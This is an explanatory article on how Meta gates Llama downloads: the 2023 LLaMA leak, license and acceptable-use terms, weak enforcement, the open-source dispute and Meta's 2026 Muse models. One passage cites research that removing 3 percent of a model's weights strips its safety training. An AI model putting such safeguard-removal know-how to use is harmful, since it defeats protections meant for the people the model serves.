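# Meta's license gate on Llama downloads and the disputes over it

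## How did Meta first restrict access to LLaMA, and why did the restriction fail?

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta let people download Llama models and run them on their own machines, but only after they had applied for access or accepted a license. Those licenses led to two disputes, one over whether Meta may call Llama open source and the other over its exclusion of users in the European Union from the versions that take images as well as text. In 2026, Meta moved on to a new family, Muse, and offered some of those models for download too.

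Meta announced the first version, called LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI), on February 24, 2023. Meta intended it only for researchers, but about a week later anyone could download it.

### Weights and gates

A publisher can release a language model's code and weights separately. The code is a fairly short program that loads and runs the model. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they hold nearly everything that makes one model better than another. LLaMA came in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The weights are also the expensive part to produce. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models.

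Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without its maker, alter it by further training (fine-tuning), and make perfect copies. A company that has released the weights can withdraw its permission, sue, or ask websites to delete their copies, but it cannot remove the copies on other people's computers. If it instead keeps the weights on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can close an abuser's account or patch the model for every user at once.

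Models whose weights people can download are called open-weight models, whatever the license allows. Some publishers gate the download, which means users must give some details and accept terms before they get the file. A publisher that reviews applicants can turn some of them down. If it only asks users to accept terms, everyone who accepts gets the file, and the terms start to matter later, when the publisher has a complaint. In February 2023, Meta reviewed applicants. Its later instructions, in *Getting the models*, describe a form and a license to accept.

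### The release of February 2023

Meta's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), invited applications for access from academic researchers, from people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organizations, and from industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. Meta would decide case by case. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Facebook that the company was "committed to this open model of research", according to BigDATAwire's *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023).

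Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run a large model, and that this had slowed work on bias, toxicity and the potential for generating misinformation. It said a smaller model would let people without much infrastructure take part. Touvron and colleagues supported this with their 13-billion-parameter model, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor. Meta said it limited access to the model to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

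*LLaMA*, Meta's project page on the code-hosting site GitHub, linked to a Google form for applicants. *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, an unofficial page on Hugging Face (the website from which people download most open-weight models), preserves what looks like the form's introduction. In it, Meta promised to review each request, tell applicants whether it had approved their "use case", and use their details only to judge eligibility. Successful applicants got an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorized the download.

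Users also agreed to Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* by clicking "I Accept" or simply by using the software. The license allowed only noncommercial research, and users could not transfer or sublicense it without Meta's written consent. Meta forbade commercial and production use, military and nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance) and biometric processing, and it applied the same bans to any data the model produced. A breach ended the license automatically, and Meta could also end it at any time by giving notice.

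Meta's license allowed licensees to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their own noncommercial research, provided they attached a copy of the license. This fits awkwardly with the idea of limiting access to a closed circle of researchers. A researcher could perhaps have passed the files to a collaborator under these terms, but offering them to the whole internet is much harder to reconcile with them.

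According to the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), Meta released LLaMA's code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run, change and share a program for any purpose, as long as they pass on the same freedoms with any version they distribute. The restriction therefore applied only to the weights.

### The leak

On March 3, 2023, someone posted a torrent link to the LLaMA weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent also share pieces of the files with one another, so the files can spread without a central host that could be shut down. The same day, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*, a user opened a pull request, or proposed edit, on Meta's own GitHub page, asking Meta to add the torrent link to its official instructions.

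The leaked files were genuine, as far as outsiders could tell. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge) reports that the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked copy with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin and authenticity, but did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Fortune, 2023) reports that Meta also said it would continue its open research practices.

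The most detailed account of the first days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model and who posted an interview transcript under the name shawwn (2023). Presser found that the torrent contained, apparently by mistake, the download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the files. Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About 90 minutes after starting work on a replacement, Presser had put a new copy online elsewhere. This is one participant's account, but it illustrates how Meta could disable its own link without stopping the spread of copies hosted elsewhere.

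Meta then turned to copyright law. Within days of the leak, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, shared a notice telling a user that Meta had asked for a LLaMA repository to be removed. Vice identified the notice as GitHub's. Delangue warned others not to upload the weights. On March 20 a contractor sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a demand under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law under which websites remove material when a rights holder complains. The contractor named one repository, under Presser's account, and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the demand to all 403 repositories in the network.

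Meta based the notice on its ownership of LLaMA and did not mention the research license. That choice makes sense, since many people who now had the files had never applied to Meta or accepted its terms. But Meta asserted copyright without explaining why billions of numbers set by automated training should count as a copyrighted work. The notice could get pages removed from GitHub, but it could not remove the torrent or the copies people had already saved.

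Even if Meta was careless in choosing whom to approve, careful vetting would have helped less than one might expect, because the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients has the same independent chance *p* of passing the files on, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To use invented numbers, if Meta approved a thousand people and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63 percent. The point of the release was to give researchers access, but each researcher Meta admitted made a leak more likely. Tracing might deter some people, and Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its records, but that would not have brought the files back.

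### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" (Hawley and Blumenthal 2023). They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

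They asked Meta nine questions and requested answers by June 15. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had put in place against a leak, and whom it had consulted about the risk. They also asked what it had done since then to track misuse, including any takedown notices, and whether it had considered keeping the weights and giving researchers access through an online interface or a restricted environment run by Meta. This was the only alternative they raised that would have avoided giving out copies. The last two questions were about whether Meta trained its models on its users' personal data.

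Senator Josh Hawley's office published the letter the same day in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). It is unclear whether Meta replied.

### Misuse and safety research

The warnings had started as soon as the files were out. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark wrote that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each additional one in circulation was another chance for someone to find a dangerous capability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious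 actor who looked for it.

These were all predictions, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to that in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, written in the week after the leak. They noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been freely available for years, yet apart from a research study, they knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously. They argued that writing lies already costs little, so disinformation campaigns are limited by something other than the expense of producing text. The same may be true of spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. They took no position on whether companies should release their models, but proposed that people rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared over the next few months.

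The senators' letter, sent three months later, provides a rough first result for that test. Hawley and Blumenthal had every reason to list the worst cases they could find, and they cited two for LLaMA itself. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. Their other cases involved other systems, including ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had never released. The senators also showed that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This was evidence of what the model could do, but they cited no case of a fraudster using it.

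The record in mid-2023 favored Narayanan and Kapoor, though less strongly than it might seem. They thought secret misuse was unlikely because the press had found so much misuse that wasn't malicious, such as students cheating on homework. But cheating is easier to detect, because the teacher who reads an essay knows the student. Someone who reads a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all, so a few months without reported cases is weak evidence that models weren't being used this way.

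The case for wider access was no better documented. Its supporters argued that flaws come to light when many people test a system, and Hawley and Blumenthal themselves granted that "many experts compellingly argue" as much. In the first weeks, however, people could point only to tinkering. One user ran the largest model on a single A100, and the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. These experiments weakened the reassurance that few people had the hardware to use the model, but they revealed little about safety. Meta already granted access to academic researchers, so anyone defending the leak on safety grounds would need to show that people without approved access would find flaws that approved users would miss.

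A leak may also be a poor way to get the benefits of openness, because careful researchers tend to respect the license, unlike people with bad intentions. The Stanford team, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, worried that if people ignored the terms on which companies shared their models, companies would share less in the long term.

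None of this establishes how much harm the leak caused, and even a clear case of abuse can't be attributed to the leak unless we know where the abuser's copy came from. Soon after the leak, a software engineer and 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega set up LLaMA as a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and users prompted it into producing hate speech. Critics had feared that the torrent would lead to this kind of abuse, but Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. If so, the chatbot could have been set up even if the model had never leaked.

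## What must a user accept to download Llama, and what does Meta check?

When Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, it opened the download, previously limited to researchers, to businesses and the general public. Applicants still had to fill in a form and accept a license. Meta asks for quite a lot of personal information and has said little about how it checks the answers. The license lets anyone who has the files pass them on to people who haven't filled in the form.

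### Downloading from Meta

A user who requests Llama directly from Meta starts with the *Request Access to Llama Models* form, which asks for first and last name, date of birth, email address, country or region, organization and job title. Meta tells applicants to give their legal name and their organization's full name "with all corporate identifiers", and warns that they may not get access to any models otherwise.

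The user then selects models and accepts the license for each. Meta replies by email with instructions and a link that authorizes the download. The link expires after 24 hours or five downloads, whichever comes first, which limits the damage if someone posts it publicly, as happened in 2023. The user can request a new link.

This procedure tests only the email address, because a user who gives a false one never receives the link. The applicant declares everything else, and Meta's instructions don't mention proof of identity, age or employment. Meta may screen the answers in ways it doesn't describe, which could explain why it insists on legal names and corporate identifiers.

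### Downloading from Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, the user needs an account and applies on the page of the model they want by filling in their details and accepting the license. Meta says this information "is reviewed". The review can take up to a few days. If Meta approves the request, the user gets an email and can download the files.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Gated models*, a publisher can grant access automatically once users share their username and email address, or approve each request by hand. It can also add its own questions to the form. Access goes to individuals, not organizations, so each engineer at a company needs separate approval. Someone the publisher rejects can't apply for that model again. The publisher can also withdraw access later without notice, though this only prevents further downloads.

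An approved user who is logged in can download the files through a browser. A program that downloads them needs an access token, a secret string that identifies the user's account to Hugging Face.

This route was more cumbersome when it began in 2023. Applicants had to get approval on Meta's own website before filling in a second Meta form, *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*, and Meta refused requests if the two email addresses didn't match. Meta describes a similar check for Kaggle, which also hosts the models. Matching addresses show that the same person probably made both requests, but not who that person is.

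Location is easier to check than a name or job title, because a website can estimate it from the visitor's IP address. Meta has a test form on Hugging Face that asks for a country and records the location of the IP address. Meta could compare the two, but the form isn't attached to a Llama model, so it doesn't show that Meta does this for Llama downloads.

### Who gets refused

Meta rejects some requests to download Llama, and people who complain about it on Hugging Face's forums generally say they got no reason. In *Reject without reason?*, JasonLee996 asked for one, and another user answered that Meta doesn't distribute Llama 3.1 to citizens of China and Russia. In *中国区的账号, 都会被拒绝?*, HLearning asked whether Meta rejects every account from the China region, and several people said they had been refused too. One advised the others to delete their requests and reapply with a different country,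 which would help only if Meta relied on the country they declared, but another couldn't find a button for deleting a request.

Nationality can't fully explain the rejections. In *Why rejected?*, awebb, a developer in the United States, described being refused after Meta had approved all of their earlier requests. In *Access approved on meta but rejected on huggingface*, feiwen, an AI researcher in the United States, had been approved through Meta but rejected on Hugging Face. In *Request to Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 Access*, Ghione, writing from Turin, asked to resubmit forms that might have contained mistakes. A Hugging Face employee replied that only Meta could help, but Ghione had already emailed Meta several times.

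People who got access have little reason to post about it, so these threads can't show how often Meta refuses requests or why. Refusals do seem easy to get around. When Ricardo asked how to appeal a refusal for Llama 2, one reply recommended ungated copies from another publisher, and another user reported downloading Llama 3.2 directly from Meta after a refusal on Hugging Face.

### What the license requires

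Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person agrees to the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by "using or distributing any portion or element" of the model. The second is aimed at people who got the files elsewhere without clicking "I Accept".

In return, Meta grants a free, worldwide license to use, copy, modify and distribute the model and to make derivative works from it. Users own the modifications they make. This license is far more permissive than the noncommercial one of February 2023.

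Most of the conditions apply when a user distributes something. Anyone who passes on the model, or a product containing it, must include a copy of the license and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Copies of the model must also carry a short copyright notice. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that a mention in the first few sentences of an "about" page would be prominent enough, but a footnote at the end of a four-page article would not.

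If a developer uses Llama or its output to train another model and then distributes that model, the license also requires the model's name to begin with "Llama". This applies even if the new model contains none of Llama's weights, such as when a developer trains an unrelated model on practice questions that Llama wrote.

Meta can end the license if the user breaches any term, and the user must then delete the model. In 2023, Meta could end the license without a breach, but it no longer can. A user also loses the license on the day they sue anyone over a claim that Llama or its output infringes the user's intellectual property.

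### The 700-million-user clause

A company can't rely on the standard license if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a version's release. It must instead ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse for any reason. The count covers users of all the company's products, including hardware and products unrelated to Llama.

Users are counted once for each version, in the month before its release. Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, so the count for that version uses March 2025. Suppose a messaging company had 690 million users that March and 800 million in May. It can use Llama 4 under the standard license despite its later growth. A rival that had 710 million users in March and 600 million in May still needs Meta's permission. If Meta had released another version under the same clause in June 2025, the May figures would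 have applied, so the first company would have needed permission for that version and the rival would not.

The clause therefore applies only to companies that were already very large at the time of release, and a startup can later grow to any size without triggering it. Fortune (2023) worked out that June 2023 was the relevant month for Llama 2 and described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. That seems right, since a safety rule would be unlikely to depend on how many people used a company's other products two years earlier. The only exception is that a large company doesn't need separate permission if it receives Llama inside another licensee's finished product.

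### What changed between versions

Meta kept the 700-million-user clause in every revision from Llama 2 to Llama 4 but changed the rules on training other models. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* barred users from improving "any other large language model" with Llama 2 or its output. Meta's FAQ describes the old ban more broadly, as covering any AI model, "LLM or otherwise". A developer who used Llama 2's output to train an image classifier would have broken the rule as the FAQ describes it, but apparently not as the license states it.

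Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 and relied on the naming rule instead. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) have the same terms on these points as the Llama 4 license.

| Version | Release date | Month for the user count | Training other models on Llama's output | Label on products and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | June 2023 | Forbidden for other language models | Copyright notice only |
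| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | March 2024 | Forbidden | "Built with Meta Llama 3"; names of derivative models begin with "Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | June 2024 | Allowed, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | August 2024 | Same as 3.1 | Same as 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 6, 2024 | November 2024 | Same as 3.1 | Same as 3.1 |
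| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | March 2025 | Same as 3.1 | Same as 3.1 |

### Forbidden uses

The license makes Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement, so a user who breaks the policy also breaches the license. Much of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers acts that are already crimes in most places, such as terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking and fraud. It also bans uses that are often legal, including military work, espionage, work for the nuclear industry and passing off Llama's output as human writing. Users must also tell their own customers about any known dangers of their AI system.

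The policy also bans using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In Meta's example, an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington may not use Llama to help manage it. Meta adds that even certified infrastructure operators may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the infrastructure, so the company could presumably use it to draft letters to customers.

Meta has added a few items since its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, including a ban on deliberately removing safety measures. This ban is hard to enforce because users can alter the model on their own computers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a 2024 article by computer scientist Peter Henderson and law professor Mark Lemley, cites research in which deleting 3 percent of a model's weights was enough to remove its safety training. The article is also the fullest account of whether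 terms like Meta's would hold up in court.

### Why the click matters

Meta's licenses are written as if Meta owned a copyright in the weights. If it does, anyone who copies them without permission infringes, even if they never agreed to the license. Ordinary open source licenses work the same way. People who ignore the terms lose their permission to copy the code and can be sued for infringement, no matter where they got it.

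Henderson and Lemley think the weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States. American copyright requires a human author. Meta's engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights also work much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't cover procedures.

Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though, like model weights, it isn't written by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This seems only partly persuasive to me, since a court could decide that choosing the training data was creative enough.

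Meta's other arguments for copyright look weaker. Meta could argue that the model contains its training data in compressed form, but it doesn't own most of that data, and copyright owners make the same argument when they sue AI companies. Meta probably owns the code that runs the model, but users can run the weights with other software.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta's main claim against a user who breaks the rules is for breach of contract, which requires an agreement. Clicking "I Accept" creates one, since most American courts enforce online terms that users had reasonable notice of.

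Even then, Meta could face preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how far preemption applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, so courts can enforce it. In 2022, another appeals court threw out a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs it didn't own. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that X couldn't use its terms of service to create a private copyright system over its users' posts. Meta's license sends all disputes to California courts, and Henderson and Lemley consider the law there unsettled on this point.

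They consider Llama 2's ban on training rival models especially vulnerable to preemption because it restricted what people could do with text Meta didn't own. They expect a ban on impersonating people to be more likely to survive because it protects something other than control over copying.

A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. In January 2024, for example, a court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached the terms of Facebook and Instagram by collecting public data without logging in. Someone who downloads Llama from an ungated page could likewise argue that they never agreed to the license. Meta would reply that using the model counts as acceptance, and its case would be stronger if the license was plainly visible on the page.

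Later scholarship hasn't settled whether such terms are enforceable. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, likewise finds that weights fit neither copyright, which protects expressive works, nor patent law, which protects inventions. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, go further and propose voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that impose many terms they can't enforce.

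### Enforcement

Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms by late 2024. Meta sent takedown notices after the 2023 leak, but they report that it gave up as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. A lawsuit would be risky for Meta because a loss could strengthen the preemption doctrine and weaken the terms it uses against companies that scrape Facebook.

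To enforce the license, Meta would first have to find out about a violation. Meta says it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. It has an email address for reports of misuse, but otherwise depends on what users publish. The naming and attribution rules are easier to check, at least when a developer admits to using Llama. But Henderson and Lemley write that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing.

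People can also avoid the form by downloading a redistributed copy. NousResearch's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a copy of one of Meta's smaller models on Hugging Face, had 28,654 downloads in one month, and its page has no access form. Offering a copy without a form doesn't necessarily breach the license, which requires people who redistribute Llama to include the terms and notices but not to collect names or turn anyone away.

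The most public test of the ban on military use came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had used an early Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its policy. It could do little else, since a California judgment would have little effect on a military institute in Beijing. A stricter download form would not have helped much either, because the researchers could have used someone else's copy.

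That same month, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. It kept the general ban, which is still in the Llama 4 policy of April 2025. Meta can do both because the ban is a promise that users make to Meta, and Meta can release them from it. It invites government agencies and their partners to write in about prohibited uses and says it will consider each request individually. In practice, military users need Meta's permission, but the rule doesn't stop those who use Llama without asking.

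## Is Llama open source?

Meta has called Llama open source since it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Llama doesn't meet the standard definition, because its license excludes some companies and forbids some uses. Meta's defenders mostly argue that a definition written for software shouldn't decide what counts as open source AI, or that the release was valuable whatever people call it. Most don't claim that the license meets the standard definition.

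### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licenses that meet it. Points 5 and 6 of the definition forbid licenses to discriminate against any person or group, or against fields of endeavor, for example by barring people from using a program in a business or for genetic research.

Days after Llama 2 came out, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The OSI pointed to two parts of the license:

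- The 700-million-user clause denies the standard license to some companies because of their size. This is the discrimination against persons or groups that point 5 rules out.
- The acceptable use policy bans whole areas of work, such as operating critical infrastructure. This breaches point 6.

Either breach would be enough. If Meta deleted the 700-million-user clause tomorrow, the forbidden uses would still keep Llama out of the category.

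The OSI didn't object to the rules on labels and names, and open source licenses often require credit. The definition allows a license to require that altered versions have a different name from the original, whereas Meta wants their names to begin with "Llama". The download form doesn't count against Llama either, because the two points are about what people may do with software once they have it. A publisher could put an open source program behind a form, and anyone who obtained it could legally repost it without one.

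### Why the OSI rejects restrictions on use

The OSI objected to Meta calling Llama open source, though it said it didn't question Meta's wish to limit competitors' use of it. Its reason was that open source developers can decide how to use a technology without dealing with anyone else. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, made the same point in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023), an opinion piece for The Register. He read the user clause as a message to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other giants that they couldn't use Llama, and neither could "your startup" if it grew as big. He was only half right about startups, since one that outgrows the limit can keep using the versions it already has.

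Stephen O'Grady, a licensing expert and co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, asked people to imagine that Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook". Linux is the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and Meta built much of its business on it. If Linux's developers had put a clause like Meta's in their license, the young Facebook could have kept using the versions it already had, but would eventually have needed the developers' permission to upgrade.

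The OSI objects to forbidden uses because it is hard to predict what a technology will be good for. Nobody writing the core of Linux could have predicted that it would run medical devices, airplanes and rockets. The OSI argued that Meta's bans cover work that might do a lot of good, such as work on controlled substances. Critical infrastructure is probably the OSI's best example, because Meta bans operating a power grid with Llama even if the operator has tested the system and found that it makes the grid safer. Meta considers requests for exceptions, but the OSI objects to users having to ask.

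The harm in a license that forbids human trafficking is harder to see. The OSI argued that even requiring users to follow the law causes problems, because laws conflict between countries and some are unjust. Trafficking is also illegal whatever the license says, so prosecutors can still charge a trafficker who used Linux. The rule gives Meta a private right to end the license, which lets Meta judge whether someone has broken the law.

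Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, told The Register that Meta had written its prohibitions so broadly that it could apply them subjectively. A mass email might count as spam, or a critical article as defamation. She also saw no public drafting or comment process, which she thought any serious new license needed.

### The Free Software Foundation and Llama 3

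The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit, judges licenses by four freedoms. The first, freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The foundation reviewed the Llama 3.1 license and reached the same conclusion as the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had about Llama 2. The OSI endorsed that review in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and said the license failed freedom 0 as well as points 5 and 6 of the OSI's own definition of open source.

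By then Meta had dropped its ban on training other models with Llama's output, which made the license more useful but did not fix the two breaches. Meta now also excluded people in the European Union from using its multimodal models, though they could still use other companies' products built on them. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) overstated this when it complained that they were excluded from using the model, but excluding people because of where they live is a further problem under point 5. A commenter on the OSI's forum quoted the same exclusion from the Llama 4 license.

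Another comment in that thread urged the OSI to enforce its trademark. But the OSI has no trademark on the words "open source", so it can't use one to stop Meta from applying them to Llama. It can refuse to approve the license and try to persuade people, which is why it asked supporters to press Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to change the terms.

### Does the training data have to be open too?

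Apart from what the license lets people do with Llama's files, there is the question of which files they need. Open source software comes with its source code, the version a programmer would edit, but it's less obvious what the equivalent is for a language model. A developer can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning the weights, but can't use the weights alone to find out what the model learned from, or to retrain it with some of the data removed.

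The OSI acknowledged this difficulty in 2023, when it said its objection held "even assuming" the term could apply to a language model. After more than a year of consultation, it published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires developers to provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release data they can't legally share, but they must describe it in detail.

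Some open source advocates thought this too lenient, since nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its training data. Llama doesn't meet even this standard, because Meta has published the weights and the code to run them but, for its later models, described the training data only in general terms.

The OSI says the new AI definition isn't needed to judge Llama, because the license already fails to grant the permissions open source requires. That seems right. Even if Meta published every document it had used to train Llama 4, an electric company still couldn't use the model to run its grid. The OSI was less fair when it accused some critics of the definition of helping Meta mislead people. Those critics could be right that the definition is flawed and still agree that Llama isn't open source.

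### Meta's defense

Zuckerberg made Meta's fullest argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He compared AI to the early days of high-performance computing, when large companies each developed a closed version of the operating system Unix. Linux won out because developers could modify it freely and it cost less, and in time it became more secure and supported more features. He expected AI to develop the same way.

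The letter listed what developers had told Meta they needed. They wanted to fine-tune models on their own data and run them without sending that data to another company. They didn't want to depend on a supplier that could change the model, raise its price or stop serving them. They also wanted low costs, and Zuckerberg said they could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

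Zuckerberg also acknowledged that giving models away served Meta's own interests. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want a competitor to control AI in the same way. Unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less. He also argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them for faults. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had said much the same about Llama 2, telling the BBC that the "wisdom of crowds" would make such systems safer.

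These arguments make a strong case for releasing weights. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records, on its own computers, gets nearly everything Zuckerberg promised from Llama, and it will never reach the license's threshold of 700 million users. But the arguments make a weaker case for calling Llama open source, because almost none of the benefits depend on whether it meets the OSI's definition. The comparison with Linux even hurts Meta's case, because Linux became a standard under a license that let its biggest users, including direct competitors, build on it without asking permission.

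When the OSI published its AI definition, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company agreed with the OSI on many things but not on this. The spokesperson said there was no single definition of open source AI and that older definitions didn't capture the complexity of modern models. That is a reasonable point about training data, where even the OSI's allies disagree, but it does little to defend Llama's license. A ban on military use restricts a field of endeavor in an AI model just as it does in other software.

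Meta could instead argue that AI is dangerous enough to justify restrictions that ordinary software doesn't need. It comes close to this in its FAQ, where it answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" without saying yes or no, stating that it uses a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. Someone could fully accept this defense of the restrictions and still think Meta shouldn't call Llama open source. The defense also doesn't explain the 700-million-user clause, which has no obvious connection to misuse.

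### Supporters who set the label aside

Some people welcomed Llama 2 without accepting Meta's description of it as open source. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, told The Register that the OSI hadn't approved the license but that Llama 2 was still "a significant release of Open Technology". She thought it would help move AI "from the hands of the few to the many". The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023) reports that EleutherAI, the nonprofit research lab, praised Llama 2 for having Meta's most permissive license yet, but said in the same post that Meta was spreading misinformation by calling it open source.

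This position makes sense. Llama 2's license was a large improvement on its predecessor's, which allowed only noncommercial research, and most businesses could use the model freely. But the label still matters because developers rely on "open source" to avoid reading every license. A programmer at a power company or a defense contractor who took Meta at its word could build a product on Llama and only later learn that the license forbids it. The label may also bring legal advantages in the European Union, where the AI Act exempts open source models from some duties.

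### The Muse models

The dispute changed in 2026, when Meta moved to its new Muse family. Meta released the first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April, so there was no download to dispute. It then released two open-weight models within about two months, under very different licenses.

The first was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on personal computers. Meta released it on August 10 under the Apache License 2.0, which the OSI has approved. The license lets anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose, but those who redistribute it must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the model open source, which is correct as far as the license goes.

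Glimmer's documentation, which the AI company Unsloth reproduces on its page for a copy of the model, describes the training data in a single sentence that lists public data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products and services. This is too little detail to let anyone build an equivalent system, so Glimmer appears to fail the Open Source AI Definition despite its open source license.

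In Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta also refers to a usage policy and says the model isn't intended for people under 18. Meta says it released all the files under the Apache license, which contains neither condition, so these are probably recommendations, unlike Llama's acceptable use policy, which is part of the contract. Meta also lists generating training data for other models as an intended use, a use it prohibited with Llama 2.

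Meta also seems to have dropped the gate for Glimmer. Hugging Face's instructions for the model begin with a short program that downloads the weights by name. They don't include a step for requesting access, which users must do before downloading Meta's Llama files.

In August, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 would "also go open source". On October 15, Meta released a version of it as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters and extra safety training. This time Meta used a new Muse Model License instead of Apache. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the license's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model without paying. Throughout the announcement, Meta calls the model open-weight and uses "open source" only for Ice Cubes, an app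 for the social network Mastodon that it used to test the model's coding.

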